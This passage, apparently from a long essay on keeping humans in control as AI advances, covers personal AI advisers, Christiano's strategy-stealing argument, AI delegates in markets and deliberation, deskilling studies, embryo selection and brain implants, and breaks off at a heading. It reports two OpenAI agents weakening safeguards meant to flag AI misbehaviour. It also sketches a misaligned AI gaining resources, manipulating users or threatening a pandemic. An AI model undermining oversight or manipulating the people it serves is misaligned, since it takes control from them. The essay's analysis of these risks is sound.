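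Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. Companies would then automate every bottleneck to growth, but might leave people some supplementary work, which adds to the economy without limiting its growth. Wages would settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income would shrink towards zero. People could still earn a decent wage from a tiny share of an enormous economy, but the economy would grow almost as fast if everyone stopped working.

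### Being useful and being in charge

People can do useful work without being in charge, and the reverse is also true. A warehouse worker who takes every instruction from software through an earpiece earns a wage but decides almost nothing. The pensioners in Moravec's future produce nothing, but they vote on how to tax the robots' owners. Similarly, a patient can choose between two operations that she could never perform.

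The experiments on teams measure usefulness. Researchers can score how well someone identifies a bird in a picture because the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Whether a town should build a hospital or a railway depends partly on what its people want, so being better at identifying birds, or even at predicting the railway's costs, doesn't give an AI the right to choose for them. People could leave most of the work to machines and still keep control, in Chin and colleagues' sense, by making such choices themselves.

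But if people insisted on approving each answer, they would often make the result worse, as with the hotel reviews. Approving goals and leaving the steps to AI should do less harm to the results, and it would divide the work roughly as the better teams did.

People would still need to know what the AI was doing in their name. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, guesses that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents at once, and notes that OpenAI recently set about 10,000 to work on a single task. In October, agents at OpenAI did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day. EconoTimes reports that two of the company's internal agents weakened the safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. OpenAI's staff still decide whether to pause or release a system, but how well they can decide depends on information that agents increasingly produce, and on skills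 that staff may lose if they rely on AI.

### Work that people want people to do

People might keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them. Chess programs have beaten every champion for two decades, yet millions of people follow human players and hardly anyone watches two programs play each other. A machine can't undercut a musician if the audience is paying to see a person perform. The same might be true of nurses, teachers and priests, and the limit on the clerk's wage would not apply to them.

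Such preferences could support a lot of work in a rich society, but the customers would need money. If most people made their living by entertaining and looking after each other, they could buy food and electricity from AI firms only if those firms or their owners also wanted human services, or if people had other income, such as shares or state payments. Preferences can also change, and a patient who wants a human doctor today may stop wanting one once human doctors are clearly more likely to make mistakes.

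The preference for human performers also does little to keep humans in control, since a chess grandmaster decides only what happens on the board. It would matter far more if people kept insisting on human judges, legislators and heads of government after AI could do those jobs better. These officials would hold real power even if they did nothing to improve the decisions, provided they could still understand what they were deciding and say no.

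## Can AI advisers keep ordinary people in charge?

People might keep control without changing themselves if everyone had a capable AI that worked faithfully for them. OpenAI has made this one of its three main goals. In June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the plan in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They want to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" and leave people "deciding what is worth doing". The other two goals are to build an automated AI researcher and to speed up economic growth while sharing the gains. They reject automating everything as unfulfilling and dangerous, and favour an international organisation that could help slow AI development when necessary.

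Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity, which gave rural Americans light in the evening and let them choose what to do with it. This is a good comparison for access, but AI can also advise people on what to choose, which electricity can't do. Altman and Pachocki also say little about how someone with a personal AGI would protect their interests against companies and governments that also had AGI, or against misaligned AGI systems.

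### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano had worked on that problem seven years earlier, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagined a world where misaligned AI controlled 1% of the resources and people controlled the other 99%. If the people split into 99 groups, each as skilled as the AI at gaining influence, there would be no reason to expect the AI to do better than any one group, so people would keep 99% of the future.

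The argument depends on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much influence. The influence must be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it. The term comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in games like noughts and crosses can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could "steal" it, meaning copy it.

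Suppose the world's resources are worth $100 trillion, and the misaligned AI and 99 human groups have $1 trillion each. The AI discovers that it can triple its money in a decade by covering deserts with solar panels. The groups' advisers discover this too, so everyone triples their money and the AI still has 1%. If there were only enough desert for one builder, each of the 100 would be equally likely to get it, so there would be a 99% chance that it went to a human group. But this requires the advisers to be as good as the AI. If they could only double their groups' money each decade while the AI tripled its own, the AI would own more than half of everything within 120 years.

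Even perfect copying would only preserve people's existing shares, however unequal. If a few hundred owners held $90 trillion of the $99 trillion, they would still hold about 90% of the world's resources afterwards. Most people also have little to invest except their labour, which would lose much of its value if AI could do the same work. A personal AGI might help them bargain or organise, but it could not make up for the fact that they started with almost nothing.

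### How copying could fail

Christiano listed many ways the assumption could fail, and thought the most important was that alignment might be too difficult. Some goals are easier to give an AI than human welfare is. If developers could build a highly capable AI that pursued paperclip production but not one that pursued human welfare, building a highly capable AI would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

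People also have to stay alive and sane. An AI can keep copies of itself on computers around the world, but a person has one body, which needs food and air. A misaligned AI could threaten people with a pandemic that would not harm it, and they could not make the same threat in return. People could protect themselves by living in sealed shelters, but most would hate it, and the AI would face no comparable hardship.

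Vulnerability to manipulation is a similar weakness. If an adviser's goal is to do whatever Maria wants, a rival can get around the adviser by changing what she wants. The adviser could screen everything she reads and everyone she talks to, but then it would decide what she knew about the world.

Other failures come from what people are willing to do. A reckless AI could take gambles that might kill everyone, which people would be foolish to copy. Misaligned AI systems might cooperate while human groups fought each other. People also want to enjoy their resources now. If people held 99% of resources and invested only a tenth of that in influencing the future, while the AI invested all of its 1%, the AI would account for about 9% of the total investment. Christiano thought this might give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic competition. He was particularly worried that people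 might give their resources to a misaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a harder problem in the comments. An adviser that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than an AI with no user to obey. One common mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy, which prevents people from knowingly copying it. Christiano replied that users could give broad instructions, such as to make money and ensure that they stay in control of it. But users would need some way to know whether the AI had carried out those instructions.

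### When AI bargains for people

People may not notice that their AI is worse than someone else's. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, each with a $100 budget. An AI model interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and what they would pay. The agents then bargained without consulting anyone, and one man ended up with the same snowboard he already owned. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

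Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences mattered because half of all items sold for $12 or less. The stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated both models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those sellers had set.

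The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and real markets may be less friendly. But the results suggest that people would need independent tests to tell whether their advisers were as good as their rivals'.

People can also lose some of the benefit of a good AI by overruling it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with the chips worth different amounts to different players. Each person played one game with an adviser that recommended moves, one with a coach that commented on their planned moves, and one with a delegate that could move for them, though they couldn't veto its moves. The same AI model played all three roles, and players could always ignore it.

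For future games, 44% of the players wanted the adviser and 19% wanted the delegate. But groups with the adviser did no better than groups in an earlier experiment that had no AI and captured about 54% of the possible gains. Groups with the delegate captured about 62%, though this difference could be due to chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. Players with an adviser or coach often changed the AI's offers or ignored them. They had 60 seconds per move and spent about ten waiting for the AI, so they had little time to think about its advice.

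Zhu and colleagues call this interference a "human filter". In their game, refusing a profitable trade was a mistake because the researchers had fixed each chip's value. Outside the game, someone might refuse one because they cared about something the AI had missed, and the filter would then keep them in control. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting a delegate act unless its user objects within a set time. That could work well for routine trades, but it protects only people who read the notices.

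### When AI speaks for a group

Advisers could also help groups agree on goals. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. Each participant writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second predicts how strongly the participants would endorse each one. The system picks one likely to get broad support, the participants criticise it, and the system revises it.

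People in a large British study rated an AI mediator's statements above those of human mediators, according to Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, which included dissenting views. The margin is modest, but an AI mediator could serve far more groups than human mediators could.

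The same paper describes the critic Volpe's objection that the system aims at consensus, which Habermas himself did not consider the purpose of deliberation. A group can agree on a vague statement without resolving its real dispute. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) partly answers this by defining common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whatever they believe privately. A mediator could then write a statement of what the group disagrees about, as an agenda for its next meeting. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out a more basic limit, which is that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform participants about the issue. They could all endorse a statement based on the same factual mistake.

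Participants still have to read and write, which limits how many debates they can join. Low and colleagues therefore built Habermolt, a public website where AI delegates deliberate for absent people. A delegate interviews its user, keeps notes on their views and joins debates when it judges it has enough information. In each debate, it writes an opinion for the user, may propose a statement for the group, and ranks all the proposals. The site picks a winner by comparing every pair of proposals. Users can correct anything their delegate has written, but they may not know about most of the debates it joins.

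The delegates' opinions were too much alike. Opinions they wrote from their notes scored 0.745 for similarity to others in the same debate, compared with 0.649 for those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, though there were only 33 of the latter. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the words "Technical safety governance is". Delegates with longer notes were no more distinctive, and delegates that users ran themselves, probably on a wider range of models, were just as similar.

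Low and colleagues suspect that the AI models' views were replacing those of the users. If so, a vote among a million AI delegates could amount to counting the views of a few companies' models many times over. People might then have less say than they do now, even though they would appear to have far more.

### Do people become too dependent to decide?

Advice can also change the person who receives it. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those with at least a moderate potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. These made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for around 40% of use. The risk was therefore highest where people were deciding how to live, and OpenAI's plan leaves those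 decisions to them.

These figures measure potential harm. The researchers found signs that people had actually adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret following its advice.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested what people can do after they lose access to AI. These are the fractions trials that Chin and colleagues cite. The first trial may have exaggerated the loss of skill, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants who had the AI could copy enough answers to stay in. In a second trial, they tested everyone beforehand. The 585 people who remained did 11 problems, either with an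 AI assistant or alone, and then three more without AI. Those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others.

The loss was greatest among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while people without AI skipped 7%. AI users who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that asking for hints protects them. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a high-school mathematics trial that supports the idea. Pupils who had used unrestricted AI later did worse on their own than pupils who had used none, but an AI tutor designed to guide pupils largely prevented this. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found, in a logic-puzzle experiment, that later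 skill was more closely linked to how much reasoning people did themselves than to how often they asked for help.

Professionals learning something new can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had programmers learn an unfamiliar code library with or without AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that, among the 52 mostly junior engineers, those who used AI scored 17% lower on a test of understanding and did not work significantly faster. AI users who asked about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had the AI write the code scored below 40%. Anthropic, which ran the trial, points out that people will need these skills to catch AI's errors.

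It is less clear whether experts lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who looked for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When working without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so differences between the two groups of patients might explain the drop.

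Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, and afterwards were about as good as before. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one, but a smaller loss is possible.

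Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across populations. Records of AI use show what people produce with it but not what they could do without it. Trials give better evidence that AI harms learning than that it harms established expertise, which suggests that people raised with personal AGIs might have more trouble overseeing them than their parents would.

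### What must a person still understand?

Losing a skill disempowers people when they need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgement. Losing other skills doesn't reduce their control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can't navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. They can still go where they want, at least while the satellites work.

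A resident might ask her AI to write to the council about a plan to clear a forest. She can do this without knowing planning law, but she needs to know that the site is a forest, in case the AI has told her it is scrubland. She also has to weigh the trees against new houses by her own values and check that the letter states her view. Sharma and colleagues use this case to show how an AI could mislead her about the facts, push her towards other values or misrepresent her. She should also know what options the AI left out and whether the council could reverse its decision. If she can only choose between two letters the AI drafted, she is closer to approving a goal than to setting one.

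An ordinary person can accept plans whose details she doesn't understand. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one commenter distinguishes plans that people can understand from plans they can evaluate only with the help of other AI systems. A patient who knows no chemistry can compare how people fared with and without a drug. This partly answers Wei Dai's objection, because people could copy a strategy they don't understand if they had a reliable way to judge its results. But the AI systems that help them judge must not share the adviser's mistakes or interests.

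Christiano wants the AI to serve the preferences its user would have after careful reflection, since she may be unable to tell whether she is in control. The same commenter objected that people change their minds when they reflect, so the present user would often be unhappy with this. An adviser could tell the resident that she would probably come to prefer the houses, and explain why. But if the AI wrote to the council in favour of the houses without persuading her first, it would have set the goal itself, even if its prediction was right.

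One way to test whether people are setting the goals is to check whether different wishes lead to different results. In Project Deal, the price a seller named affected the result, but telling the agent to bargain hard did not. Researchers could test Habermolt's delegates by having a user reverse her opinion in the interview and checking whether her delegate reversed its position too.

People would also need time to check what their advisers do. If a personal AGI made a thousand choices a day and its user spent an hour reviewing them, she would have 3.6 seconds for each. She could review only the important ones, but something would have to select them. Habermolt sends each user a weekly email about one of their delegate's actions, chosen by another AI model as the one it rates most likely to misrepresent the user.

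## Could biology make people intelligent enough in time?

Biological enhancement would improve decision-makers' own abilities, which even the best adviser leaves unchanged. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop companies from developing superintelligence, then make some people more intelligent, and let those people work out how to build it safely, if anyone ever does.

### The case for augmenting people first

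*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the alignment problem is solvable but too hard for today's researchers. Their main worry is that researchers who think they have a solution are usually wrong. Alchemists were also wrong when they thought they were close to turning lead into gold, but a mistake about superintelligence might kill everyone. AI can't easily do the research instead, because an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best scientists would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.

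People "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might do better. Yudkowsky and Soares hope they would catch their own rationalisations and expect an idea to work only when it would. Such people would also have human emotions and motives from the start, whereas nobody knows how to give these to an AI reliably. But if overconfidence is the main problem, outside review and records of failed predictions might also reduce it, and both could be used now.

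Enhanced people might also help without solving alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, suggests that they could design better treaties and institutions. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), the blogger tsvibt argues that enhanced people would weaken the motive for building AGI, because they could supply many of the cures and inventions people want from it. That seems right about the desire for cures and inventions, but companies and armies also want AGI to beat their rivals.

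Joe Carlsmith's version is more flexible. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* discusses how AI systems might do the research needed to make AI safe, with enhanced humans, including whole brain emulations, as an alternative. Building a trustworthy AI researcher requires some success at giving AI good values, but an enhanced human might have human values by default. Carlsmith adds that anyone who thinks even a trustworthy AI researcher would fail has to explain why enhanced humans wouldn't. *AI for AI safety* suggests using AI to develop the enhancements sooner.

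None of this means that enhanced people could compete with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" and compare the attempt to using 1908 technology to build a cyborg horse that can race a Model T Ford. Their plan requires many enhanced researchers working for years or decades, so it depends on a halt to AI development, which a later section discusses.

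### What embryo selection can do

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer one embryo to the womb. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ. The parents then choose which embryo to transfer, and nobody changes its DNA.

The expected gain over an average embryo from the same parents is

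*gain* = *E*(*n*) × *r* × *σ* / √2

Here *E*(*n*) is how far the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations; *r* is the score's correlation with the trait; and *σ* is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ. The √2 is included because siblings have only half the genetic variance of the whole population, as *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains.

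Suppose a couple has ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variation in IQ. *E*(10) is 1.54, and *r* is the square root of 0.10, or 0.32. The gain is 1.54 × 0.32 × 15 ÷ 1.41, or about 5 points. Each additional embryo adds less. *E*(*n*) is 1.87 for twenty embryos and 3.24 for a thousand, so having a thousand embryos instead of ten would only about double the gain. Even ten healthy embryos is optimistic for most couples.

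Estimates differ mainly because researchers assume different scores. In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed a much better score than any then available. Gwern, an essayist who extended their work, used the best score of 2016 and also estimated a ceiling for scores based on common variants. Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that the scores available to them would add only about 2.5 points, and checked their theory against data from large families. *Science fictions* used a lower ceiling than Gwern's, taken from comparisons between siblings.

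| Estimate | Variation in IQ explained | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern, best score of 2016 | about 3% (implied) | 3 points |
| Worked example | 10% | 5 points |
| *Science fictions*, ceiling | 14% | 6 points |
| Nucleus Genomics, 2026 | 19% | 7.2 points |
| Gwern, ceiling | 33% | 9 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 50% (implied) | 11.5 points |

Nucleus is an American company that sells embryo selection under the slogan "Have your best baby". Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. Its headline figure of 14.3 IQ points is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, twice the gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo over an average one.

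Nucleus's 19% is above the ceiling in *Science fictions*. Differences in the tests might explain part of the gap, because a short, unreliable intelligence test makes any genetic score look less accurate than it is. The largest new study of siblings doesn't provide independent evidence. Turkheimer (2026) notes in *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability* that it covered 500,000 pairs and 14 traits but left out cognitive ability because of "ethical restrictions", which he thinks are foolish.

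Even if Nucleus is right, the score is a weak predictor of any one child's IQ. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the chosen child would outscore a randomly picked sibling about 69% of the time, compared with 50% without selection. In September 2026, the US advertising industry's self-regulator concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal.

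Small gains matter more across a large population. Among 100,000 children, about 3 would normally have an IQ above 160. If their parents had all selected for a gain of 5 points, the number would be about 10, assuming IQ follows a bell curve that far out. This could eventually give the world more exceptional scientists, but it wouldn't reliably produce anyone smarter than Einstein.

Parents in the United States can already buy polygenic screening of their embryos. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that this screening was not ready for clinical use and that choosing traits such as intelligence was outside the scope of reproductive medicine, but its opinion is not legally binding. In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved.

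### Repeated selection and gene editing

Larger gains would require selecting more than once. Researchers would take stem cells from the best embryo, grow eggs or sperm from them, combine these with eggs or sperm from other selected embryos, and select again. They could fit several generations into a few years, with no children born in between. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add up to 65 points. With the 10% score from the worked example, five rounds would add at most about 25 points. The real gain would be smaller, because selection uses up useful variation and a score becomes less accurate as embryos become less like the people in the original data.

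The missing step is growing the eggs and sperm. Researchers have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but by late 2025 nobody had made a usable human egg that way. Regulators would also have to decide whether to allow a child from such an egg, and then whether to allow a child from an egg with several generations of laboratory ancestors.

Gene editing could in principle add useful variants that neither parent has. But it requires knowing which variants cause the effect, whereas selection can use scores based on variants that merely tend to be inherited alongside them. Suppose each correct edit adds 0.2 IQ points. A hundred edits would add 20 points if researchers had identified every causal variant, but only 10 if half their choices were wrong, and the fifty wrong edits would add risk for no benefit. Editing can also cut DNA in the wrong place, or change some of an embryo's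 cells and miss others.

People have edited embryos that became children, but not to raise intelligence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. Many countries ban the practice, and since 2015 the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering trials of it. Visscher and colleagues (2025) calculated how editing many genes at once might change disease risk, but nobody has shown that such editing would be safe in a human embryo.

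### Changing adult brains

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Denecke and Korpan argued in 2023 that editing genes in an adult's brain might make that person much more intelligent. Doctors already edit genes in living patients. In 2025 an American team treated a baby with a rare disease by correcting a single mutation in his liver.

The brain is much harder to edit. A treatment would have to make many edits in billions of cells, which are difficult to reach and mostly don't divide. Many of the genes that affect intelligence probably do so while the brain is forming, so editing them in an adult might achieve little. A company would also have to persuade regulators to let it risk harming the brains of healthy people. Editing adults is in theory the fastest of these methods, but it has the least evidence behind it.

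### Twenty years to grow up

A child conceived in December 2026 would be born in September 2027 and turn 20 in 2047. She would probably need several more years before she could do original research.

AI systems are improving much faster than that. In March 2025, public models could complete tasks about one hour long roughly half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR measured that length at 27 hours. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours around the child's first birthday and a 40-year career before her third. Her first twenty years would contain about 67 doublings, too many for the trend to be a sensible forecast.

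The trend could be wrong in several ways. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would move each date by only about four months.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's data with what AI does inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure is growing much more slowly than the forecasts predict.

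But embryo selection would be too slow even after a large correction to METR's estimate. If we cut the 27 hours by a factor of 41, to about 40 minutes, and assume that the length of task AI can complete doubles only once a year, AI would still reach tasks that take a person a working year when the child was ten. Completing long tasks isn't the same as superintelligence, and progress could stall, but a plan that depends on AI happening to stall for two decades is a poor one.

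Progress may also be speeding up. METR examined Anthropic's own research in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't fully check METR's finding because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

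AI might speed up the biology too, as Carlsmith hopes, but it can't make children grow up faster. Researchers would also have to wait to learn whether a method worked. *The link between genes and kids' IQ shifts as they grow up* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of thousands of British children in which the link between common genetic variants and IQ grew stronger from age 4 to age 16, so tests on small children would miss part of the effect. A cautious programme that tested each group as teenagers before enhancing the next might need sixteen years for each step, and a halt would have to last through every step.

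### Is it safe, and who would get it?

Nobody yet knows how embryo selection affects children in the long run. Partly for this reason, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* advises against routinely choosing embryos by polygenic screening alone. Selecting for one trait can also change others. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* found that siblings with more genetic liability to autism had higher cognitive ability at 16, by the equivalent of about 1.4 IQ points per standard deviation of liability. Selecting embryos for IQ might therefore make autism slightly more likely.

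Supporters can reply that parents might have had the chosen embryo anyway, so its genes are no more unusual than its siblings'. This is a good answer for a single round of selection, but not for repeated selection or large-scale editing, which could produce combinations of genes that no person has ever had. So the methods that could make people much more intelligent are also the ones that most need decades of testing.

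Access would be unequal at first. Gwern estimated that embryo selection added only about $2,000 to the cost of IVF, but IVF is expensive, and polygenic scores usually work best for people of European ancestry because most of the data comes from them. Governments could pay for treatment and collect better data. Competition might still push parents to use selection when they would rather not. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026), Fechtel argues that screening companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the start of life.

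Demand for embryo screening could be high. In a survey of 1,467 Americans, 61% were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits (Dolan, 2026, *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*). When respondents had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it might be enough to enhance a research team rather than everyone. But a small enhanced team could use its abilities to take power from everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this worry is reasonable. They would enhance people slowly, begin with visibly altruistic people, and put them in institutions with well-designed incentives.

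### The charge of eugenics

In *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball calls embryo selection eugenics. He finds it sinister to offer parents a service for picking the embryo they find most genetically acceptable. The usual reply is that twentieth-century eugenics programmes sterilised and killed people against their will, whereas these parents choose for themselves. Coercion was the worst part of eugenics, but critics also object to ranking lives by their genes. Parents' free choices could still leave disabled people with less support and more contempt.

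A state programme to breed researchers would be closer to the old eugenics than a private clinic is, because officials would decide which traits the world needed. The children would also grow up knowing that the state had created them to do research. They would have to be free to refuse, so the programme could not count on all of them becoming researchers.

Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* more broadly accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of wanting a halt only to prepare for posthumans who would replace our species. It quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He added that this is not the choice people face. His hopes for the distant future don't affect whether a halt would make people safer today, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that people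 who reject enhancement can still support a halt. But those hopes matter to anyone deciding whether to let an enhanced team plan what comes after it.

### Would cleverer people be wiser or kinder?

Intelligence helps people reach their goals, including bad ones. Von Neumann, one of Yudkowsky and Soares's two examples, reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* compared people with very high and very low genetic scores for intelligence. Those with very high scores did much better than average on cognitive and educational measures as adults, but the two groups differed very little in behaviour problems. This suggests that selecting for intelligence would not make people much better or worse behaved.

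Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that it would. They point out that some very intelligent people are altruistic, and that others have some chance of telling them apart from people who only seem kind. People have much more experience of judging each other than of judging AI. But parents choose an embryo decades before anyone can judge the adult's character, so a programme would have to raise many gifted children and later choose trustworthy adults from those who wanted the job.

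Wisdom is harder to test for than intelligence, and ordinary people would have to make that choice about people who are better than them at seeming wise. They would then have to decide whether to accept the team's design for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the rest of us could still understand modestly enhanced people. If so, the team could explain its reasoning to other scientists, who could check it for mistakes even if they could never have found the answer themselves.

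## Could brains be joined to computers or copied?

Joining adults' brains to computers would avoid the twenty-year wait for enhanced children to grow up. Some AI developers also hope this connection would end the contest between humans and machines by making them one system. Copying a brain into a computer would go further, because the copy would have no biological parts.

### The case for merging

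Elon Musk founded Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, in 2016. He has argued that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people in roughly the position of house cats. He has also argued that people fall behind AI partly because they send information to computers so slowly, for instance by tapping a screen with their thumbs. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes the company's vision as achieving symbiosis with AI by increasing the bandwidth between humans and machines (the amount of information the link can carry).

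Sam Altman's blog post *The Merge* (2017) called a merge of people and AI "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI should be on one team. The merge he described could involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun with smartphones.

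Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, described a longer route in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Brain-computer interfaces would come first, cutting the delay between a person's thought and a computer's response from seconds to milliseconds and making it easier to ask for facts or advice. Biological improvements to the brain would follow, and eventually people might upload their minds, which would also let them keep backups in case of accident. Buterin thought this was the most natural way to have both superintelligence and a future in which people are "not just pets".

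In 2026 Buterin warned against lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI. An agent that checks with someone every minute has a short feedback distance, while one that runs for a month on money it has earned has a long one and can go badly wrong before anybody corrects it. Brain-computer interfaces appeal to Buterin because they would shorten the distance from the human side.

Altman's argument has a gap, because conflict between people and AI would come from their different goals, and a faster connection wouldn't change those goals. Giving the delivery company's thieving driver a better radio wouldn't make him honest. So a merge could help people supervise AI that was already roughly aligned, but it is much less clear how it would help with AI that wasn't.

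### How an interface reads and writes

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse that a nearby electrode can pick up. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Vance, describes Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, as the first recipient of Neuralink's implant. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a small disc of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement.

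To work out what someone wants from electrode recordings, software called a decoder has to learn which patterns of neural firing go with which intentions. When a user tries to move a paralysed hand to the right, the decoder registers which neurons become more active. When the same pattern comes back, it moves the cursor right. Speech decoders learn the patterns for movements of the mouth and throat, and choose the most likely words.

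Brain signals drift, so users have to keep retraining their decoders. Neuralink has reduced this work by training a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants. *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026) reports that some decoders then lasted weeks instead of days, and some users needed about ten minutes of calibration a week rather than ten minutes a day.

Writing to the brain means making neurons fire, usually with a small electric current. It can produce sensations such as a touch or a flash of light, but it is much less developed than reading from the brain. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials for controlling devices and decoding speech, but the company's trial of an implant to restore sight, which would have to write signals, has not yet begun. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a different approach, which Neuralink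 patented in November. Neurons grown outside the body would sit on the brain's surface and grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would make them fire.

Even an excellent device for writing to the brain might not let people download skills. Jiang points out that a pianist's skill depends on her own hands, muscles, hearing and years of corrected mistakes, so her brain activity would not fit a beginner with different fingers. Stimulation might still speed up practice. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge.

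### What implants have achieved

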